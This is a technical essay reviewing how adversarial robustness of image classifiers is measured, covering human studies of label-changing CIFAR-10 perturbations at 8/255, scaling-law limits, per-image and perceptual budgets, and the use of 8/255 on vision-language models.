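That model still ranked first on the RobustBench leaderboard in April 2026. The second entry is the same network with a small modification called MeanSparse. Its accuracy is 75.28% under AutoAttack, but 73.10% under an attack adapted to the modification. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% for a network built on self-attention. Wu, Song and colleagues ran AutoAttack themselves, and the April 2026 leaderboard doesn't list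 their model. The leaderboard is a poor guide to recent work. According to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), it lists 98 robust models for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, none published after 2024.

The best published scores have moved little since 2024. Better attacks don't change them much either. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) ran longer sequences of attacks on several leading models and lowered their accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points.

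### How the raters judged the images

Three members of the research group each labelled 5,258 pictures, the attacked and original versions of all 2,629 images. They worked in batches on a web page, at their own pace over several days. For each picture they chose one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and marked their confidence as low or higher. They saw each original only after labelling its attacked version. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that can classify pictures, labelled the attacked versions as a fourth rater.

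Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. GPT-4's confidence didn't count. The second condition requires high confidence because people who were unsure often guessed right, whereas people who were confident had usually seen the object. By this rule 1,902 of the images were valid and 727 were invalid.

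The rule for counting a picture as valid is lenient. If two people confidently call a picture a dog and a third confidently calls it a horse, its original label, the picture counts as valid even though its majority label is now "dog".

If an image counted as valid only when a majority of the three people labeled it correctly, between 727 and about 1,219 images would be invalid, or 7.3% to 12.2% of the test set. All 727 images already counted as invalid would fail this stricter rule, since at most one person labeled each correctly. The paper's percentages imply about 985 wrong answers in total on the valid images. An image fails only if at least two people are wrong, so at most 492 valid images would fail.

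By the same arithmetic, for each of about 300 of the 727 invalid images, one person chose the original class, but with low confidence. With ten classes to choose from, many of those answers could be lucky guesses.

### Clear changes of class

Bartoldson and colleagues call an invalid image deceptive if most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network. About 284 of the invalid images, or 39%, are deceptive. The paper's examples include a cat that now looks like a bird and a horse that now looks like a dog. In the originals, the true class is much easier to see, and nothing resembles the new class.

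Other invalid images are classed as ambiguous because they show no clear object. One rater said afterwards that the attack could blur part of the object into the background.

| Attacked test images | Number | Share of the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Network right | 7,371 | 73.7% |
| Network wrong, image valid | 1,902 | 19.0% |
| Network wrong, image deceptive | about 284 | 2.8% |
| Network wrong, image invalid for another reason | about 443 | 4.4% |

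The raters could still find the original class in 1,902 (72%) of the images the network got wrong, so most of its errors are real. Leaving out the invalid images raises its accuracy by 5.8 points to 79.49% (7,371 of 9,273), still far below the 93.68% it scores on clean images.

Only the deceptive images give an upper bound on ε\*(x), the label-changing distance. If people accept the dataset's label for the original images, a majority rule puts ε\*(x) at or below 8/255 for each deceptive image, so the customary budget is too large for roughly 2.8% of CIFAR-10 test images. The share would be smaller under the 70% rule that Tramèr and colleagues used for digits, because two people out of three is only 67% and all three would have to agree. The ambiguous images give no bound on ε\*(x), but they still break the assumption behind the benchmark.

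The true share of images with ε\*(x) below 8/255 could be much higher than 2.8%. AutoAttack is designed to fool the network, and it changes what people see only as a side effect, because attacks on robust models tend to add features of another class. Perturbations designed to change people's labels might change more of them, as the hand edits did on digits.

### What the human score of 90.46% measures

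The paper also estimates people's accuracy on the whole attacked test set. The three people labeled an average of 1,675 of the 2,629 images correctly, or 64%. Assuming people would also be right on all 7,371 images that the network got right, their total is 9,046 out of 10,000, or 90.46%. The same calculation gives 85.31% for GPT-4, which got 1,160 of the 2,629 images right.

People mislabel some of these images even without an attack, so the 90.46% figure does not show that the attack spoils nearly 10% of the images. Bartoldson and colleagues report that people's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the originals. If that means 25 percentage points, people got about 89% of the originals right and missed about 300. If it means a quarter lower, they got 85% right and missed about 400.

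So the attack accounts for about 6 of the 9.5 points between the human score and 100%, and about 3 or 4 have nothing to do with it. Under the same assumption about the unseen images, people would score about 96% or 97% on the unattacked test set.

Errors on the originals may also account for some of the 727 invalid images, because the validity rule depends only on the attacked version. An image that nobody could recognise before the attack would count as invalid afterwards. The network had a clean accuracy of 93.68%, so it misclassified 632 images without any attack, and all of them are among the 2,629. If the team followed AutoAttack's usual procedure and left these images unattacked, the raters saw all 632 twice in identical form, and any of them judged invalid were simply hard to recognise.

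The paper doesn't report how many of the 727 original images people had also failed to label correctly. This is the most useful number it omits, and it could be computed from the raters' answers.

When people misclassify an original image, its label may still be correct. The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% accuracy on the clean test set, according to Bunzel, so the pixels nearly always contain enough information for a network to recover the label. People can't always recover it from an image of 32 by 32 pixels, as Borji's pilot study also found.

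Excluding the invalid images raises the estimated human score to 96.46%. The score stays below 100% because the average person missed about 17% of the images the rule classifies as valid.

### Scaling laws that level off near 90%

The other evidence for a limit comes from scaling laws, formulas that predict a network's performance from its size and the amount of training data. Bartoldson and colleagues adversarially trained WideResNets of eight sizes on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images and fitted the loss on attacked test images with

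L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are fitted constants (α is an exponent, not a step size). As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and only E remains. The fit gives E = 0.48 for synthetic images as good as real ones. A second fit converts the loss L into accuracy as 1.2575 − 0.7496·L, which gives 89.8% when L = 0.48. By this formula, no amount of computing power gets a network of this kind above about 90%. Matching the human score would take around 10^30 calculations, which the paper estimates would take 25,000 high-end chips 3,000 years.

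The paper treats the closeness of 89.8% and 90.46% as support for both numbers. Some connection between them is plausible because training also uses attacks, which can make labels wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues show a horse that their training attack turned into something between a horse and a dog. Training on wrong labels of this kind would keep a network's loss above zero, however large the network became.

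The match between the two numbers is weaker evidence. The team also fitted a more complicated formula, which gives E = 0.52, and the same conversion then gives a limit of 86.8%. The first formula levels off at about 84% when the images come from one of the best generators the team used instead of a perfect one. All of these figures are extrapolated well beyond the data. The team's best network corresponds to a loss of about 0.68, and nobody has trained one near 0.48.

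The human score also includes the 3 or 4 points that people lose on unattacked originals. Those losses shouldn't limit a network, since ordinary networks hardly lose anything on these images. If invalid images were the only obstacle, the limit on a network's accuracy would be 100% minus 7.3%, or 92.7%. That figure comes from attacks on one network, and attacks on a better network would produce a different set of invalid images.

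So the agreement to within a point is probably a coincidence, even if the limit itself is real. One could test whether invalid images cause the plateau by refitting the scaling law at a budget of 4/255, where far fewer images should be invalid. If they do cause it, the plateau should rise towards 100%.

### Three raters, one network and tiny pictures

The raters were three of the researchers, who knew that every attacked picture had fooled their network. It's hard to say which way this pushed their answers. A rater who sees what might be a dog, and knows the picture was attacked, may guess that it was originally something else, which would make the image more likely to count as valid. A rater who expects people to be fooled may give up sooner. The web page also showed raters how often they had been right and how often they had agreed with the network, so they could adjust as they went. They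 were also familiar with CIFAR-10, and people who had never seen its blurry thumbnails would probably have done worse.

Three people are also too few to settle the label of a single image. Fazlija and colleagues similarly consider earlier user studies of attacks without a pixel limit too small to be statistically meaningful. More raters would help only if the validity rule were based on the share of raters who agree. Under the current rule, an additional rater can make an invalid image valid but can't make a valid image invalid. With 30 raters, two or more would often pick the original label by luck, so almost no images would be invalid.

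Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that the study is small and have put 25 of the images online as a *Human Perception Robustness Quiz*, where visitors label the attacked version of each image and then the original. The quiz could collect many more answers, but it isn't neutral, because visitors read at the start that these perturbations trick people, and those who take it are people who enjoy such quizzes. Twenty-five images also can't show what share of the 10,000 test images is invalid.

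The 7.3% figure is specific to AutoAttack on this network. A less robust network would fail on more images, but a larger share of them would probably still show their original class, since attacks on ordinary networks mostly add grain. Subtracting 7.3 points from the error of any other model on the leaderboard is therefore risky. The bound on ε\*(x) doesn't have this problem, because if people see a dog where there was a horse, the bound holds whichever network's gradients produced the picture.

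The human score depends most on the paper's assumption that people would label the other 7,371 images correctly, since nobody looked at them. Sharif and colleagues' participants correctly labeled 91% to 93% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 photographs. The images that a robust network gets right are probably easier than average, but if people missed only 5% of them, the human score would fall from 90.46% to 86.8%. The paper notes that its figures don't represent how people would perform if someone attacked them directly. Such an attack would look for perturbations that mislead people, and could start with the 7,371 images that this network still classified correctly under attack.

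The effect of image size on this finding is harder to assess. CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32 pixels, so an animal's head may cover only a few dozen pixels, and slight changes in a few places can alter what it looks like. The finding is sound for CIFAR-10, and the problem affects any score on that benchmark. An attack on a normal-sized photograph has more detail to overcome.

### Against the claim that 8/255 is imperceptible

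Addepalli and colleagues claim that perturbations of 8/255 are imperceptible on CIFAR-10, and the training method in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* assumes the same of even larger ones. When training for a budget of 16/255, it treats all perturbations up to 12/255, three quarters of the budget, as imperceptible and trains on them with the original label. It allows the network's prediction to move towards another class only for perturbations above 12/255.

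The 727 invalid images show that the claim about 8/255 is not true of every image. It still holds for a typical image, since at least 88% of the test set passes even the strictest reading of the majority rule above, if the unseen images kept their labels. Addepalli and colleagues also looked at attacks on weaker models, which may well have changed fewer labels. Their best CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench scores 58.04%, almost 16 points below the network that produced the invalid images.

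Addepalli and colleagues report that an image's contrast is related to whether an attack within a given budget can change its label. This would help explain why the failures at 8/255 affect some images and not others. Comparing the contrast of the 727 originals with that of the rest of the test set would check this without new raters.

The quiz page describes its perturbations as both nearly imperceptible and enough to make people choose a new label. Both can be true, as with the handwritten 3 that becomes a 5, because a horse that has been changed into a convincing dog looks like an ordinary blurry photograph of a dog. A rule that allows only perturbations people can't detect would allow such a picture.

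### Scoring since 2024

Bartoldson and colleagues proposed leaving invalid images out of the CIFAR-10 test, but in April 2026 the leaderboard still listed their own model at 73.71%, its score on the full test set, and had no separate column for valid images. In May 2026 the first item in the news list on the software page that Croce and colleagues maintain was still from May 2022. New papers also use the full test set. For example, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), which proposes a faster form of adversarial training, tests on it at 8/255 with AutoAttack.

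That paper also shows how small the differences between methods have become. It reports 50.45% robust accuracy for a small network, 0.46 points above the best published fast method, a difference of 46 images. Bartoldson and colleagues found almost 16 times as many invalid images. The comparison may still be fair if invalid images lower both methods' scores by about the same amount, but robust accuracy alone can't show whether they do.

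Bartoldson and colleagues cite Gaziv and colleagues' results as a sign that invalid images also occur in ImageNet's larger photographs, but leave open how much they affect other benchmarks. The share found for CIFAR-10 can't be assumed to hold for ImageNet. The usual ImageNet budget, 4/255, is half the CIFAR-10 budget, which should protect labels. But ImageNet has 1,000 classes, including many breeds of dog, so a much smaller change might move a picture from one class to another. ImageNet models are also less robust than CIFAR-10 models, averaging 46.69% robust accuracy across the 30 that Bunzel lists. Attacks therefore succeed more often, and fewer of the successful ones may need features that people would recognise.

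## Replacing one budget for all images

An attack at 8/255 can make a CIFAR-10 horse look like a dog to people, while other photographs in the same test set stay recognisable at twice that budget. Researchers have responded by changing the budget, the training, the distance measure or the test set, and some have dropped the budget.

### Lowering the budget until every label survives

A single budget keeps every label unchanged only if it is below the smallest ε\*(x) in the test set. In a large collection that minimum is close to zero, because some images already lie on the boundary between two classes. A tester would have to remove those images first or accept a budget that keeps most labels unchanged, but not all.

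A lower budget also misses real errors. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli and colleagues combined the Square and RayS attacks, whose perturbations usually seem to leave the class recognisable even at 16/255. One network they tested was a WideResNet trained with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which perturbs the network's parameters as well as the images. It classified 56.17% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under AutoAttack at 8/255, but only 30.87% under Square and RayS at 16/255. On at least a quarter of the test images, then, the network withstood AutoAttack at 8/255 but failed under Square and RayS at 16/255. For the SVHN house numbers, the corresponding share between 4/255 and 12/255 is at least 40%.

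Testing only up to the smaller budget misses these errors, and an attacker has no reason to stay within that budget if people still recognise the picture. The argument is weaker because nobody asked raters whether these particular images had kept their labels.

### Raising the training budget

Defenders could instead train at the larger budget, as Addepalli and colleagues did on CIFAR-10 with several existing methods. Each table cell gives accuracy after training at 8/255, then at 16/255. Friendly adversarial training stops each attack early. The white-box attack is GAMA-PGD, a strong variant of PGD.

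| Training method | Clean images | AutoAttack, 8/255 | White-box, 16/255 | Square, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 81.12 → 64.93% | 48.58 → 46.21% | 15.77 → 26.73% | 26.47 → 32.25% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 84.36 → 75.27% | 48.14 → 47.34% | 15.18 → 22.93% | 25.07 → 29.47% |
| AWP | 80.47 → 71.63% | 49.87 → 40.55% | 19.66 → 15.92% | 28.51 → 24.16% |
| TRADES | 80.53 → 75.30% | 49.42 → 35.12% | 19.27 → 10.10% | 27.82 → 18.87% |

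Standard adversarial training lost 16 points on clean images and gained 6 points against Square. AWP and TRADES lost accuracy everywhere, even under attacks of the size they had trained on. The training itself probably went badly, since conflicting labels alone can't easily explain that loss. A network that had learned to keep the original label at 16/255 would score well at 16/255, even if that label was wrong.

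Shaeiri and colleagues, whose method Addepalli and colleagues also tested, argue that the loss stops improving too early when training starts at a large budget. They instead train at 8/255 and switch to 16/255 for the last five passes through the data. With PGD, this gave 72.04% accuracy on clean images, 7 points higher than training at 16/255 throughout but 9 points lower than training at 8/255 throughout.

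### Contrast as a guide to each image's budget

With a separate budget for each image, a tester could use large perturbations on images that keep their label and smaller ones on images that would lose it. But it is hard to find the right budget for each image. Addepalli and colleagues suggest that it depends largely on contrast, and that attacks change the class of low-contrast images at smaller budgets.

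How much a given budget can change an image's appearance depends on the image's contrast. Suppose a bird is 30 levels darker than the sky behind it, on a scale from 0 to 255. An attacker who can change every value by up to 15 levels can lighten the bird and darken the sky until the outline disappears. A budget of ε can erase any edge with a difference of up to 2ε between its sides, or draw an edge of that strength on a flat area. At ε = 8/255, the limit is 16 levels. A black cat on snow keeps its outline at that budget, so any dog features the attacker adds would appear on a cat that is still clearly visible.

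The evidence is a set of example pictures from CIFAR-10 and SVHN, in which low-contrast images take on another class at budgets where high-contrast ones still look like their original class. The researchers generated each attack at the largest budget and then cut it down to fit the smaller ones. Attacks generated separately for each smaller budget might have changed the class sooner, so both groups may be less robust than the pictures suggest.

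They also sorted test images by contrast and found that their own defence outperformed AWP by a wider margin on high-contrast images. This fits the hypothesis, but the test compared two networks and no raters labelled the images, so it doesn't show how large a perturbation must be before people change their label.

MNIST digits show that contrast alone can't determine the budget. Their strokes differ from the background by nearly the full pixel range, so erasing one completely takes a budget of about 0.5. Yet people relabelled most of the hand-edited digits at 0.4, when the old strokes were still brighter than the new ones. The location of the attacker's changes also matters, and a single contrast value doesn't capture it.

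### Budgets that follow the network's own difficulty

Other methods let the network decide how far to perturb each training image. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman proposed instance-adaptive adversarial training in 2019, and Addepalli and colleagues credit them with noticing that the size at which people's labels change differs between images. Two related methods keep one nominal budget but stop the attack early on some images:

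- Friendly adversarial training stops after the network has misclassified the perturbed image a set number of times.
- Adversarial training with early stopping (ATES) stops when the margin passes a threshold. The margin here is the gap between the network's highest class probability and its probability for the true class.

Both methods relax their limits as training goes on. Images near the network's decision boundary receive smaller perturbations than images far from it, so the effective budget varies by image.

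At a nominal budget of 8/255, ATES was 3 points more accurate than ordinary PGD training on clean CIFAR-10 images (84.29% against 81.12%) and almost equally accurate under AutoAttack (48.56% against 48.58%). At 16/255, friendly training was 10 points more accurate than PGD training on clean images, but 4 points less accurate under the white-box attack at that size.

Neither method uses information about people. An image can be difficult for the network but obvious to a person, and stopping early then means that training skips an error it should correct. The network can also be confident about an image that people would relabel, as the certified digit classifier was. The margin is useful for making training easier, but it doesn't estimate ε\*(x).

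### What separate budgets allow in theory

Yang and colleagues' classifier, which returns the class of the nearest known image, also works when each image has its own radius, equal to half the distance to the nearest image of another class. A photograph far from other classes then gets a wide guarantee, whereas with a single radius the closest pair of differently labelled images in the collection would limit the guarantee for every image.

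Giving each image x its own budget below ε\*(x) can make it impossible for a network to be robust on every image. Suppose a picture w lies within ε\*(x) of a cat x and within ε\*(z) of a dog z. By the definition of ε\*, people would not put w in any class except "cat", nor in any class except "dog", so they must find it unrecognisable. But if both budgets are large enough to include w, a robust network would have to call it both a cat and a dog. This happens with the concentric spheres, where every point on either sphere has an ε\* of 0.3 and a point halfway between the spheres lies within 0.3 of both.

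Halving every budget removes the conflict. Neither ε\*(x) nor ε\*(z) can exceed the distance between x and z, so the regions with halved budgets around them don't overlap. The other solution is to require nothing of the model on unrecognisable images, which Addepalli and colleagues include among the ideal goals of a defence.

The theory depends on knowing ε\*(x), but studies with raters give only upper bounds on it. Some of the budgets in a published list for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would have to be lowered whenever someone found smaller perturbations that changed people's labels. Still, the same list would apply to every network, so raters would not have to repeat their work each time someone trained a new one.

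### Training differently on label-changing images

Oracle-aligned adversarial training, the method that Addepalli and colleagues propose, keeps a single budget but stops treating every perturbation inside it alike. Ideally, a network would keep its answer where people do and follow them where they change. Labelling images by hand during training would cost too much, so the method relies on two kinds of attack that tend to produce each sort of image. For CIFAR-10, with a final budget of 16/255, training goes as follows:

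1. For the first quarter of training, attack each image within 4/255. After that, raise the budget steadily towards 16/255.
2. Until the budget reaches 12/255, push the network's prediction on the attacked image towards its prediction on the original, while also training on the original with its label.
3. Above 12/255, alternate between two kinds of batch. For the first kind, run an ordinary attack at a reference budget of at least 16/255. Since the network is already fairly robust, this attack tends to add features of another class. Cut the perturbation down to the current budget and train the network towards a blend of two predictions, α·f(x) + (1 − α)·f(x + δ̂), where δ̂ is the perturbation before the cut. The weight α falls from 1 to 0.8.
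4. For the other kind of batch, make the attack maximise the classification loss minus λ·LPIPS(x, x + δ), so that it avoids large perceptual changes. Train the network to keep its original prediction. The weight λ rises from 0 to 1.

Suppose the network gives an image of a frog probabilities of 0.90 for "frog" and 0.05 for "deer", and gives the heavily attacked version 0.10 and 0.80. With α at 0.8, the target becomes 0.74 for "frog" and 0.20 for "deer". The blend lowers the network's confidence in the old label, but it wouldn't train the network to label this attacked image "deer" even if every person did.

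The table compares the method with AWP. Each cell gives AWP's accuracy first, then the method's. The standard budget is 8/255 and the larger one is 16/255, except on SVHN, where they are 4/255 and 12/255. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet, used here at 160 by 160 pixels.

| Images | Clean | AutoAttack, standard budget | Square and RayS, larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.36 → 85.32% | 56.17 → 58.04% | 30.87 → 35.31% |
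| CIFAR-100 | 62.73 → 65.73% | 29.59 → 30.35% | 14.96 → 17.15% |
| SVHN | 91.91 → 94.61% | 75.72 → 77.96% | 35.49 → 39.24% |
| Imagenette | 82.73 → 82.98% | 57.40 → 59.31% | 42.52 → 48.01% |

The method is better throughout, apart from a negligible loss on clean CIFAR-10 images, and on a small network it takes about as long to train as AWP (7 hours 16 minutes against 7 hours 27 minutes). It is less clear that these gains come from its treatment of label-changing images. When the researchers switched off both the blended targets and the LPIPS term on a small CIFAR-10 network, clean accuracy fell from 80.24% to 77.16%, while accuracy under Square at 16/255 rose slightly, from 31.16% to 32.01%. Also using 16/255 from the start cut clean accuracy to 71.64%, so the gradual increase in the budget contributed more to clean accuracy than the two label-related parts together. Those parts recover clean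 accuracy, but they don't seem to add resistance to large perturbations that keep the label.

The researchers also prove that, for a large enough λ, the attack with the LPIPS term always keeps the label people give the image. The theorem guarantees little, because a very large λ penalizes any change so heavily that the best attack leaves the picture almost untouched. They set λ to 1 after inspecting pictures. In their examples, a much larger λ made the attack too weak to fool the network.

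### Measuring the budget in a learned perceptual distance

LPIPS could also replace the norm. The attacker could then use any perturbation with LPIPS(x, x + δ) ≤ b, where b is the new budget. This budget might allow a slight shift of the whole picture, which changes thousands of pixel values but not the label. In 2021, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi worked on defences against attacks bounded this way, computing LPIPS with AlexNet, an early image classifier.

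The result depends on which network computes the distance. LPIPS separated label-changing attacks from label-preserving ones only when it used an adversarially trained network, not AlexNet. This is probably because faint, meaningless patterns change an ordinary network's activations as much as a real change in the object does. Adversarial training suppresses the network's response to those patterns but not to larger features.

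But a distance based on a robust network's activations misses any change that doesn't affect them. If the activations were constant, every pair of images would have distance 0 and the budget would permit any change. A distance based on the certified digit classifier might be small between a 3 and the 5 drawn over it. Addepalli and colleagues say they still use Lp norms because a distance that always agreed with people would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier.

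### Removing invalid images from the test

Leaving invalid images out of the test, as Bartoldson and colleagues propose, biases the score in the network's favour. Raters look only at images the network got wrong, so removing some of them can never lower the score. If an attack changes the label people would give an image but the network keeps the original label, the image stays in the test and counts as a success. An image that was unrecognisable before any attack is removed only if the network gets it wrong.

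The corrected score also depends on the raters. Suppose two networks each get 7,000 of 10,000 images right, and raters reject 800 of the first network's errors and 300 of the second's. Excluding the rejected images gives corrected scores of 76.1% and 72.2%. The whole gap comes from human judgements, and the number of rejections depends on the rule for counting those judgements. If Bartoldson and colleagues had required a majority of their three people to give the original label, their network's corrected score could have been as high as 83.9% instead of 79.49%.

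A fairer version would remove the same images for every network. But which images become invalid depends on the network under attack, so a shared list would have to include every image that became invalid for any network, and it would grow with each new leaderboard entry.

Bartoldson and colleagues also want to fix the problem earlier by designing attacks that produce only valid images. The attack with an LPIPS penalty is one attempt. If the penalty is too weak, the attack still changes the label people give some images, and if it is too strong, the attack misses real errors and the network looks more robust than it is.

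### Letting people decide, with no fixed limit

Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, used no fixed perturbation limit. They generated pictures with BigGAN and perturbed the activations inside the generator instead of the finished pixels. Changes to its early layers alter large features such as an object's shape, and changes to later layers alter textures and colours. In one example, a picture of a volcano gains erupting lava, a darker sky and a rocky outcrop, and the classifier then labels it a goldfish.

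The search starts with a tight limit on the size of the activation changes and loosens it until the classifier returns a wrong class picked at random beforehand. Five people then vote on whether the unperturbed picture shows its intended class. If a majority says yes, those who voted yes judge whether the perturbed picture still shows that class. Each classifier's score depends on how large the changes must be to fool it without changing the human label.

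The method reveals errors that a pixel budget can't. The table gives the average size, measured in the generator's activations, of the changes that fooled each classifier. Larger numbers mean a more robust classifier.

| Classifier | Early layers, coarse changes | Last layers, fine changes |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained, L2 | 33 | 141 |
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity 4/255 | 29 | 102 |
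| EfficientNet, ordinary training | 97 | 24 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 89 | 7.4 |

Adversarial training made classifiers more robust to fine changes but less robust to coarse ones. Dunn and colleagues suggest that robust classifiers have to rely more on coarse features, so they are more affected when those features change. These averages include every perturbation that fooled the classifier, whether or not the judges later accepted it.

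Human judges are the main expense. The unperturbed pictures alone need roughly 15,000 votes, because there are four classifiers, four sets of layers and about 192 pictures for each combination. The judges rejected about 28% of these pictures because the generator had not produced a convincing example of the class. The procedure also favours the original label, since the people who judge a perturbed picture of a volcano have just confirmed that the original showed a volcano.

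Dunn and colleagues mention that it would be cheaper to fix a maximum size for the changes and skip the judges. They warn that this trades one kind of mistake for another, since any maximum admits some pictures that have changed class and excludes others that have not. A pixel budget leads to the same two errors. The new budget would also be harder to share, because its units depend on one particular generator.

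### Why the fixed budget persists

Anyone with the original and altered files can check an L-infinity budget by subtracting one from the other. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* reports checking 120,000 attacked images this way and finding none that exceeded 8/255. Learned distances and panels of raters don't give such a definite answer.

A fixed budget also makes attacks simpler. After each PGD step, the attacker only has to clip the pixel values that have moved too far. No comparable formula gives the nearest image within an LPIPS budget, so the attacker has to search for that image or add a penalty to the loss, as oracle-aligned training does. Certificates also depend on the simple limit, because interval bounds start from a known range for every pixel.

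The main advantage of a fixed budget is that it makes results comparable. Two groups that report robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 have tested against the same set of allowed perturbations, even if they worked years apart and never shared a network. With per-image budgets, they would first have to agree on a list of budgets, and with human labels they would need similar raters and the same rule for counting answers. This is a strong argument for keeping the fixed budget as a common measure of pixel change, though that budget doesn't show exactly how much change would lead people to relabel an image.

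### From thumbnails to vision-language models

Researchers now commonly use 8/255 well beyond CIFAR-10, including on large vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in words. These models usually work with pictures much larger than CIFAR-10's 32 by 32 pixels.

*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* lists 8/255 as the standard L-infinity budget. By average LPIPS, its attack changes a picture about as much as a two-pixel crop does, but by SSIM the crop changes it far more (0.696, against 0.892 for the attack). LPIPS also varied widely across the attacked images. One had an LPIPS of 0.385, almost six times the mean and close to the average that *RAID* reports at 32/255. The researchers call the perturbation small but don't claim it is invisible. They computed LPIPS with AlexNet, so even a low value would be weak evidence that people would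 still give the image the same label.

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) also use 8/255 for most of their attacks in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, as a compromise between effectiveness and image quality. They report that the perturbation's visibility "varies considerably across examples". Even at 4/255 or 8/255, their attacks tend to add some perceptible features, which can show in high-resolution pictures.

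The paper's example of a barely noticeable perturbation is in a photograph of a smartwatch, and its example of a more visible one is in a screenshot of a newspaper article. Elsewhere, the paper gives the smartwatch's budget as only 4/255, so part of the difference in visibility may come from the budget. The rest may come from the images, because a page of text has large flat areas where faint noise is easy to see.
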